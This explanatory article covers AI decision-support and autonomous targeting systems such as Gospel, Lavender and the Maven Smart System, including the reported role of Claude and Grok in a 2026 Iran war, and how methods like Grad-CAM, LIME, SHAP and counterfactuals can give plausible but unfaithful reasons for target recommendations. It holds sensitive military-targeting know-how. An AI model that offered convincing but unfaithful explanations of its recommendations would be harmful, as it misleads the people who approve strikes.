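# Explanations of AI target selection in war and whether they can be trusted

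## How AI systems come to recommend or select targets

Targeting is the process of deciding what or whom to attack, and how. Over the past decade, several armed forces have begun using artificial intelligence in this process. Some programs search drone video for vehicles. Others compare a population's phone records with those of known fighters, or rank possible targets by importance. These systems usually produce recommendations for a person who makes the decision, but some weapons select and attack targets by themselves.

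A person who receives a recommendation to strike may want to know why the software made it, and so may a lawyer reviewing the strike beforehand or an investigator examining it after it has gone wrong. Engineers can make most modern software of this kind output reasons for its recommendations. It is harder to tell whether those reasons describe what actually produced a recommendation, because more than one model is usually involved.

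### From sensor data to an approved target

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several into four phases. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose a means of attack; forces find the target and attack it; analysts assess the damage. In practice, the phases overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones.

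Most of the choices that need explaining fall in the second phase. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows one simplified, fictional case through the steps. But Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, says advanced militaries already use every type of software in the case.

An army is watching a town across the border using satellite images, intercepted phone traffic and hacked street cameras. The first model is a detector, which compares new satellite images with older ones and flags whatever has changed. In a month it flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Someone could already question why it flagged this building, when towns are full of trucks. Airwars notes that detectors of this type may fail to tell a threat from ordinary variation.

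Next, data fusion software attaches records from separate sources to one object or person. In the story, a phone enters the zone around the community centre and sends a text message. One model translates the message, and the words "launching soon" in the translation set off an emergency procedure. Another program uses telephone registration data to match the phone's SIM card to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The analyst on shift wants to check the translation but does not speak the dialect, and no translator is on duty. A mistake at this point passes unnoticed to the next stage, which receives a name and a sentence but no indication of how uncertain each one is.

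Scoring turns the joined record into a number. In the story, the model gives Christo a seven on a scale from one to ten for the likelihood that he belongs to the opposing army, and the system treats anyone at seven or above as a member, a threshold that people chose. An explanation of the score can list what raised it (social media posts, contacts, six phone calls and three trips past a military base) without explaining why the threshold is seven rather than eight. The analyst has three minutes for this evidence, reads only some of it and confirms the rating.

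Blanchard and Bruun observe that software for prioritising targets influences which candidates its user sees and concentrates on. People rarely ask for an explanation of this ranking, because they don't ask about candidates whose files they haven't opened.

The next stage is approval. In the story, a drone films the site, image-recognition software labels four people loading the trucks as military-aged males from their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike. By then at least five pieces of software have contributed: the change detector, the translator, the registration match, the risk score and the image recogniser. A one-sentence explanation on the commander's screen would have to cover all of them.

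### Weapons that do not wait for a reader

The software in that sequence is a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions to a person who decides whether to act on them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the third phase, the attack itself, whereas decision-support systems can appear in all four phases. People specify a type of target in advance, and the autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with that description. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

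When a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only if someone believes the output and acts on it, so that person could first read the system's reason and doubt it. An autonomous weapon can attack without anyone reading a reason first. It could store one, but the readers would be the engineers who test the weapon or the people who investigate what it did. A supervisor may be able to override the weapon, but it can attack whether or not the supervisor understands why it selected the target.

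The same hardware can be either kind of system, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system also engages the target on its own. Switching modes changes whether anyone could use an explanation before the target is engaged.

### Gospel and Lavender

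Two Israeli systems have drawn the most argument. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other structures, Lavender with people.

In AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, Tal Mimran, an international law specialist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who has taken part in targeting deliberations, describes Gospel as the last in a chain of programs. The Alchemist collects information. Fire Factory, which IEMed (2025) traces to the 2021 operations against Gaza, sorts it into categories, and Gospel turns the result into possible targets. He estimates that Gospel produces around 200 targets in a week to ten days, which would take 20 to 30 intelligence officers about 300 days. He adds that parts of the chain are as simple as if/then rules. Such a rule can serve as its own explanation, unlike a statistical model trained on thousands of examples.

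In an account of both tools last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe Gospel more cautiously, as software that suggests to an intelligence analyst which physical objects deserve a closer look. The analyst must independently examine the "basis and validity" of the suggestion in light of the sources it rests on. An authorised officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The requirement to examine the suggestion is the closest the official account comes to describing the reasons a Gospel user gets. It implies that the analyst can reach the underlying sources, but the account does not describe what the analyst sees on screen. Even a list of sources would show only what went into the software, not how the software weighed it.

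Another, less reserved IDF statement, quoted by the Northeast Herald, said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match would be hard to interpret, because it may mean that the software is always right or that the analysts have stopped disagreeing with it. According to Mimran, the second can happen because users have to explain why they depart from the system but not why they follow it.

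Accounts of Lavender contradict each other. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and were directly involved with these systems. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, searched for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost every one of those residents a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, describes a machine of this type without naming Lavender. It lists features that could raise a person's rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently.

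The officers said the system marked some 37,000 people at its peak. The number depended on the threshold, which changed. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., recalled that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about their affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised its sweeping use. The 90 per cent figure cannot be extended to people marked later under a lower threshold.

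From then on, the officers said, they did not have to find out why the machine had marked a person or look at the raw intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check was that the target was male. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. If these accounts are accurate, explanations played no part in these approvals, whatever the software could show. It is not established what, if anything, Lavender displayed beside its rating.

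The IDF rejects almost all of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine every target. The denial appears to conflict with footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that compares people with lists of known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The passages quoted by the magazine do not name Lavender, and the speaker also insisted that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

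*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) raises a separate objection to the 20-second figure. A footnote says that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. The paper relies on later press reporting for this and presents no evidence of its own. The NZ Herald reports an intelligence official's assurance that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from such systems. Neither source fully answers B.'s claim, which concerns one officer's practice with one class of target in the first weeks of a war. Only logs of the approvals would settle it, because an army can require independent examination in its written procedures but suspend it under pressure, and a duty to sign sets no minimum time for reading.

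Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The officers told +972 that when a Hamas member gives his phone to a son or brother, the rating is applied to the phone's new user. Software could explain that rating accurately even though it was assigned to the wrong person.

### The Maven Smart System and Claude in the Iran war

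The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, is better documented, at least superficially. Palantir builds the software for the Pentagon, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how it works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. The system puts many streams of intelligence on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models find objects in satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each, and people review these labels. A user can then select a detected target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or missiles available to strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch its effects in the same program.

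Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, entered the system through Palantir's AI platform. A former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

The war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest test of AI targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons for them. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested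 hundreds of targets, with precise coordinates and an order of importance, and the Guardian reported that it also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Post's account of real-time targeting comes from three people familiar with the system, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*.

Sources disagree about how much of this work Claude did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's tasks: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Sources told CNN that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) considers it a mistake to treat Claude as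 the main driver of targeting, since Maven is the more important system, and would not call even Maven an "AI targeting system". Claude was also not the only language model involved. The Debrief quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, crediting xAI's Grok with helping US forces send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

This uncertainty matters for explanations. Suppose an analyst asks the language model why a certain building ranks high. The computer-vision model that drew the yellow box is a different program, and the ranking may come from yet another. The language model would then be describing what other models did, and it might not have access to their workings. It is unclear whether analysts ask Maven such questions or what answers they get. CSIS describes boxes, labels and ranked strike options in some detail, but does not mention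 the screen showing why a target was nominated.

American officials have mostly addressed who makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and that humans always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a Pentagon official told CNN that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. These statements could all be true even if a commander never saw the reasons for the AI's recommendation. Bloomberg has since reported that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven in the February strike on a primary school in Minab. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault,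 according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

An essay in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds per decision, obtained by dividing a day by a thousand strikes. This isn't directly comparable to the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, which comes from B.'s description of his own work. The 86 seconds are an average that assumes decisions were made one at a time, but several teams can work at once, and planners may have approved many of the first day's targets before the war began.

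### Explanations that convince and explanations that are true

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output generated after, or separately from, the computation that produced the output. A language model's answer about a yellow box would be an example. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what caused the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

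An explanation can be plausible but completely unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what led the model to its output. In an invented example, a model labels a lorry in a drone image as a rocket launcher, and a second program explains that the lorry has long tubes on its flatbed. The analyst sees the tubes and agrees. Later an engineer edits the tubes out of the image, and the label stays. When she also removes the earth wall around the lorry, the label disappears. Launchers in the training images nearly always stood behind earth walls, and the model had learned to rely on the walls. A lorry carrying irrigation pipes and parked behind a farm embankment would get the same label and the same convincing explanation.

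A faithful explanation would have read "earth wall around the vehicle". This would have been useful because an analyst who read it would have known to distrust the label.

### Who asks for an explanation

People at different stages of the process need different things from an explanation, so one that helps someone at the start may be useless to someone at the end.

The operator, usually an intelligence analyst, has little time to judge a single output. He needs to find out whether the software is wrong in this case, so he must know what the output mainly depends on and be able to check it. If a man's rating depends mainly on a phone, for example, the operator should use the time to check who carries that phone now.

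Commanders rarely have time to review each piece of evidence. Lyngaas writes that commanders or their advisers have to know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. They also need to know how often the system errs in conditions like the current ones, which they cannot learn from an explanation of a single output.

A legal adviser needs the reason for a target's nomination to connect with a legal category. The IDF's procedures, for instance, permit strikes on objects that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and on members of organised armed groups. "Changes phones often" fits neither category, even if it accurately describes what affected the score. According to War on the Rocks, British doctrine adds a policy adviser, who asks whether a lawful strike is also wise. The reasons for the nomination have little bearing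 on that question.

Engineers look for patterns across thousands of outputs, and plausibility doesn't help them do this. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers, which he thought made the system more likely to pick out civilians. A fault like that can be obvious across many outputs even when no single case reveals it.

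An investigator works backwards from a strike to the decisions behind it. Gary Corn, once a senior lawyer on the staff of America's highest-ranking military officer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. According to War on the Rocks, the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. An investigator therefore needs a faithful account of why the software produced its output, and also the account shown on screen at the time. Even if the account on screen was unfaithful, it is evidence of what the person who approved the strike had read.

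## Explaining a classification or score after the fact

Post-hoc explanation tools usually explain one output of one model at a time. An engineer gives the tool the model, the output and the input that produced it, such as an image or a row of facts about a vehicle. The tool returns a coloured picture, a list of numbers or a sentence.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that the methods behind these tools define importance differently. The most important input may be the one with the steepest gradient, the largest Shapley value or the largest coefficient in a simpler stand-in model. These definitions can rank the same facts in opposite orders, as a small invented model shows.

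### A vehicle with three features

A drone films a vehicle, and a model scores it on three yes-or-no features:

score = 0.6 × (near depot AND in convoy) + 0.4 × heat signature

The part in brackets counts as 1 if the vehicle is both near a known arms depot and in a convoy, and as 0 otherwise. The heat signature counts as 1 if a thermal camera detects a hot engine. Any vehicle that scores 0.5 or more goes on a list of possible targets. This vehicle has all three features and scores 1.0. The baseline is a vehicle with none of them, which scores 0.

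The three features have only eight possible combinations. Heat gives 0.4, either alone or with just one of the other two. Depot and convoy without heat give 0.6, but either alone gives 0.

The simplest way to explain the score is to remove one feature at a time. Removing either the depot or the convoy lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.4, and removing heat lowers it by 0.4, to 0.6. The depot and the convoy therefore rank equally, ahead of heat. The three falls add up to 1.6, although the score was only 1.0, because the same 0.6 is counted once for the depot and again for the convoy.

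Something similar happens with real images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank, has been the main test of target recognition on such pictures for more than 25 years. Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an experiment by Belloni and colleagues on a network that recognised 98 per cent of the vehicles. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent when they removed the ground around the vehicle, and to 27 per cent when they hid the vehicle instead. These falls of 65 and 71 points add up to more than the original 98, so they cannot be separate shares of the network's accuracy. Perhaps the network needed vehicle and ground in combination, as the invented model needs depot and convoy. Or perhaps any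 image with part of it removed was too unlike the training images for the network to handle.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to an output. The simplest version uses gradients. It takes an image, a class such as "tank" and a model whose internal calculations the tool can access, and it computes a derivative for every pixel:

importance of pixel i = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

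Here y is the model's score for the class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The map shows which pixels would change the score fastest if they became slightly brighter or darker.

A gradient needs inputs that can change by small amounts. For the vehicle, d (depot), c (convoy) and h (heat) can be numbers between 0 and 1, with multiplication in place of AND. The score is then 0.6dc + 0.4h. Its derivatives are 0.6c for the depot, 0.6d for the convoy and 0.4 for heat. When all three features are 1, the derivatives are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the same numbers as before.

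For a lone, cold vehicle near the depot, c is 0, so the depot has a gradient of 0, while the convoy has a gradient of 0.6. The steepest gradient belongs to a feature the vehicle lacks. Gradients measure how sensitive the score is to a change, not which evidence produced the score.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) also objected in *Grad-CAM* that a map made from pixel gradients, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, looked nearly the same whether it explained "cat" or "dog". Their method, Grad-CAM, works with larger units than pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responded at each place. Filters in the last of these layers tend to respond to recognisable parts of objects, and their feature maps still preserve location.

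Grad-CAM first finds a weight for each feature map Aₖ. It calculates how the class score y would change with each cell of the map, then averages over the map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets any negative total to zero:

heat(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i,j))

The tool then stretches this grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour. The coloured areas show where the network's filters responded to something that raised the score for the chosen class. A model mistook the lorry for a rocket launcher because of the earth wall around it, so a faithful map would colour the wall.

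The grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 cells on each side, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A small vehicle and the wall beside it could share a cell. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". According to *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023), Grad-CAM also may not highlight each object accurately when an image contains several of the same kind, which is a problem for vehicles parked in a row.

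Setting negative totals to zero also removes evidence against a class from the map. If a red cross on a lorry's roof lowered the lorry's score for "military truck", the map for that class would leave the roof uncoloured, and the analyst would have to request another class's map to find that evidence.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, illustrates how two such maps might help an operator. In its invented scene, a submarine's periscope picks up three vessels, and the software cannot clearly classify one of them as military or civilian. To show that the scene is realistic, the researchers trained a classifier on 20 ship classes from a Jane's database of warships and gave it a photograph of a whaling boat. The highest score was 28 per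 cent for "training ship", which they treat as a civilian class, followed by 20 per cent for "patrol boat", a military class.

They explained both scores with RISE, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image, records the score each time and colours the pixels that tended to be visible when the score was high. The map for the military score marked the harpoon at the bow, and the one for the civilian score marked the rigging. In the story, the officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat.

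The heat map only marked a place, and a person had to recognise what was there. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB picked this photograph for the demonstration, so it does not show how often a map would settle such a doubt. They suppose that the classifier had not been trained on whaling boats. If so, the map could help to explain a confused output, but it could not supply the missing class.

Grad-CAM needs the model's internals, which a supplier may keep secret. Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, tried to get around this at the American defence company Raytheon. As a stand-in for the closed model, they trained a second network, whose internals they could see, to count engines in satellite images of aircraft. Then they ran Grad-CAM on the stand-in. Many of the maps coloured wings, tail and engines, as one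 would hope. Others coloured a single wing, or the edge of the image, barely touching the aircraft. A similar stand-in for counting tail fins did not seem to work at all.

Even a perfect map would have explained only the stand-in model. Stramandinoli and colleagues trained the stand-in on the dataset's labels, so it learned to count engines correctly. It did not necessarily learn to count them the way the closed model does, because two networks can give the same count for every aircraft while using different parts of the picture.

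Grad-CAM often highlights the background in radar images. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied it to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy on MSTAR and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, found that Grad-CAM marked the background in some radar images of ships and aircraft, and took this as a weakness of the method. Their alternative multiplies each feature map by the radar image. It highlights almost the whole of each ship and picks out details such as the bow and stern.

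It is doubtful that the improved maps explain the network's decisions any better. Metal objects are usually bright in radar images, so the multiplication moves colour towards the ship whether or not the network used the ship. Sun and colleagues judged the maps by how well they covered the target. If their network had learned to use the surrounding water or tarmac, Grad-CAM's marks there would have been correct, and the tidier map would have hidden the problem.

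Networks can learn to identify a vehicle from its surroundings. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. The ground therefore contains enough information to identify the vehicle's class in most cases, although a network trained on images that include the vehicle may use less of that information.

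A network that relies on the ground around a vehicle does worse in new places. Shaya tested a network on ATRNet-STAR, a larger radar set of civilian vehicles, using scenes absent from its training data, and it was 22.8 per cent accurate. A network trained and tested on the vehicles alone was 30.8 per cent accurate. If a heat map highlights the ground, an analyst therefore has reason to distrust the label, especially when the army has moved to new terrain.

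### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that works with any classifier. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, assumes that even a complicated model behaves roughly like a simple one close to a single input. It needs the input and permission to run the model many times. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explainable AI in remote sensing, describes the procedure, which comes to this:

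1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise. For an image, these are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and brightness.
2. Make many altered copies, each with some pieces missing. In an image, a plain colour covers the missing patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give copies that resemble the original more weight.
5. Fit a linear formula to the scores and read its coefficients as the importance of the pieces.

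In symbols, let z be a list of ones and zeros that marks which pieces a copy keeps, f(z) the model's score for that copy and w(z) its weight. LIME looks for the formula

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

that makes the total of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible. Usually it also limits the number of pieces with a coefficient other than zero, to keep the explanation short. The coefficients answer the question of how much each piece adds to the score in the best linear approximation around this input.

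The vehicle has only eight possible copies, so LIME can use all of them. With equal weights, each coefficient is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. That gives 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.4 for heat and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for both the depot and the convoy. Heat now ranks first, although it ranked last when features were removed one at a time.

The complete formula is −0.15 + 0.3 × depot + 0.3 × convoy + 0.4 × heat. Someone might use it to predict what would happen to this vehicle if one feature were wrong. The formula gives 0.45 without heat, so the vehicle would drop off the list, and 0.55 without the depot, so it would stay. The model itself does the opposite, giving 0.6 without heat and 0.4 without the depot. A linear formula cannot represent the AND, and when all eight combinations are weighted equally, it spreads the error over all of them, including the one the analyst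 is looking at.

The ranking also depends on how much less weight LIME gives to more distant copies. Suppose a copy's weight is multiplied by r for each missing feature. The coefficient for heat stays at 0.4, while those for depot and convoy are each 0.6/(1 + r). With r = 1, all copies count equally and the depot and convoy coefficients are 0.3. With r = 0.5, all three features tie at 0.4. As r approaches zero, only the copies closest to the vehicle carry much weight, the depot and convoy coefficients approach 0.6, and LIME gives the same result as removing one feature at a time.

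An engineer chooses this setting, and an operator would probably never see it. With many features, LIME must also draw a random sample of copies, so two runs may give slightly different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. Researchers nevertheless use LIME on radar images, along with Grad-CAM and Shapley values, according to *EMWaveNet* (2024).

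### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the model's score as their winnings. Given an input, a baseline and the ability to run the model, SHAP divides the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score among the features.

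The idea is to start from the baseline and add the features one by one. Each feature receives credit for the change in the score when it arrives. Because this change can depend on which features are already there, the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

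The three features can be added in six orders. Heat adds 0.4 in all of them, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The depot adds 0.6 in the three orders where the convoy comes before it and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The convoy's value is also 0.3, so heat again ranks first.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values combine among attribution methods. The values add up to the whole difference to be explained, here 1.0. Features that contribute equally get equal values. A feature that never affects the output gets zero, as the vehicle's colour would. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values in those two models.

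These properties guarantee that the score is divided consistently, but a Shapley value does not predict what the score would be without a given feature. An operator who sees 0.3 beside "near depot" may assume that the score without the depot would be 0.7, well above the threshold, when it would be 0.4.

What the single values leave out is that depot and convoy only work together. A second calculation can recover this. For any two features i and j, it takes the score with both, subtracts the scores with only one of them and adds back the score with neither:

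v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The result is 0.6 for depot and convoy, whether or not heat is present, and 0 for heat paired with either of the others. An explanation that showed the interaction between depot and convoy would reveal the AND.

The gap matters in another scenario invented by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, in which software monitors movements around a military camp and shows SHAP values as bars. A vehicle might trigger an alarm mainly because of its speed combined with its direction. Speed alone may be harmless, since a car can be speeding away from the camp. Separate bars for speed and direction would split their combined effect between them, as they do for depot and convoy, and the officer would have to guess that the alarm depended on the combination.

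Shapley values also depend on the baseline. A model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in the missing ones from a background set of examples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different background set changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. Suppose an engineer takes the background from footage of the depot's own car park, where every vehicle is near the depot but none is hot or in a convoy. Then the depot gets 0, the convoy 0.6 and heat 0.4. The model, the vehicle and its score have not changed, but the convoy is now the top reason. This is reasonable, because being near the depot does not distinguish the vehicle from others in the car park.

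Filling in features separately can create cases that hardly exist. Removing heat from the invented vehicle leaves a moving convoy with cold engines, yet the model's score of 0.6 for it still goes into the calculation. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, argue that assuming features are independent often makes SHAP's explanations wrong for models with many inputs, such as pixels. They trained an image generator on MSTAR so that the calculation could use realistic radar images, and combined the result with ordinary SHAP.

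When people rated validity from 1 to 10, this combination scored 5.95, ordinary SHAP 5.70 and Grad-CAM 1.00. The same table reports "infidelity", which doesn't depend on people's opinions and measures how badly a map predicts changes in the output when someone disturbs the image. Hu and colleagues credit their own method with the best result, but Grad-CAM, which people rated least valid, has the lowest infidelity in the table.

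Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for many features, because each added feature doubles the number of combinations, and thirty features have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), estimates the values from a sample of these combinations by fitting a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does but with different weights.

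*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by dividing each MSTAR image into three players: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter. That leaves only eight combinations, as with the invented vehicle. The researchers, at China's National University of Defense Technology, still had to decide what to put in place of a missing region. They used faint random noise because black would resemble a radar shadow.

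In half of the eight networks compared, clutter had a larger share than the vehicle. In ConvNeXtTiny, clutter had nearly 50 per cent and the vehicle 27 per cent, while in AM-CNN the vehicle had 53 per cent and clutter 27 per cent. Both networks recognised between 97 and 99 per cent of the test images, so the difference did not show in their accuracy.

In A-ConvNet, one of the smaller networks, the vehicle's own Shapley value was negative for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, meaning that the vehicle's presence on average lowered the score for the correct answer. Li and colleagues also measured interactions, and in seven of the eight networks the strongest one was between vehicle and clutter. These shares apply only to correct classes and to one choice of filler, but they measure how much a network depends on the ground, which a heat map of a single image cannot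 do.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. It needs the input, the ability to run the model, the threshold for the decision and some rule for which changes count as small. The tool then searches for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x and falls on the other side of the threshold:

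minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.5

For the vehicle, let the distance be the number of features that change. Removing either the depot or the convoy lowers the score to 0.4, while removing heat leaves it at 0.6. Two explanations are therefore equally small: "The vehicle would not be on the list if it were away from the depot" and "The vehicle would not be on the list if it were outside a convoy". Neither mentions heat, although heat has the largest Shapley value.

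Heat cannot affect whether a vehicle goes on this list, because a vehicle with both depot and convoy scores at least 0.6 and any other vehicle scores at most 0.4. Heat only affects how high a listed vehicle ranks. Much of the conflict with Shapley values comes from this difference between the score and the decision. If an engineer calculated Shapley values for the decision itself, with 1 for "listed" and 0 for "not listed", the depot and the convoy would get 0.5 each and heat would get 0.

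Changing the threshold also changes the counterfactual explanations. Suppose the army lowers it to 0.35, much as officers said the Israeli army lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets. Removing one feature no longer takes the vehicle off the list, and removing both depot and convoy still leaves a score of 0.4 from heat. The smallest change that works is to remove heat and either depot or convoy, so every counterfactual explanation now includes heat. The gradients, LIME coefficients and Shapley values of the score don't change, because none of them uses the threshold.

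Images are harder to explain this way because the smallest pixel change that alters the classification may be meaningless to a person. Stramandinoli and colleagues describe StylEx, which trains an image generator to find visible attributes that affect a classifier and then alter one of them in the picture. An analyst could compare the original with a version without tubes or an earth wall. However, Stramandinoli and colleagues caution that people may not be able to interpret the attributes StylEx finds.

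When several counterfactuals are correct, someone can choose to show the most presentable one. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have received the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank deliberately withholds a shorter explanation, that she would have received the loan if she were a man. A targeting system could likewise always show "in convoy", which sounds military, and never "near depot", which also describes people who live next to the depot.

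Counterfactuals can also give away secrets. In another of their loan examples, the explanation reveals the income at which the bank approves an application. An enemy who obtained the vehicle's explanations would learn to drive with larger gaps between lorries.

Readers can also easily mistake a counterfactual about the model for one about the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system denied someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. If the invented vehicle left the convoy, its score would fall to 0.4, but leaving would not change whether it was a military lorry. The explanation shows what the nomination depends on, but not whether the vehicle is a lawful target.

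### What "the main reason" refers to

None of these methods made a mistake about the invented vehicle.

| Method | Depot | Convoy | Heat | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | How fast does the score change with a slight change in this feature? |
| Removing one feature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | How far would the score fall without this feature? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | How much does the feature add on average over all eight combinations? |
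| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | How much does it add among the vehicle's closest copies? |
| Shapley value, baseline of no features | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | What is the feature's fair share of the score? |
| Counterfactual, threshold 0.5 | named | named | not named | What is the smallest change that would take the vehicle off the list? |

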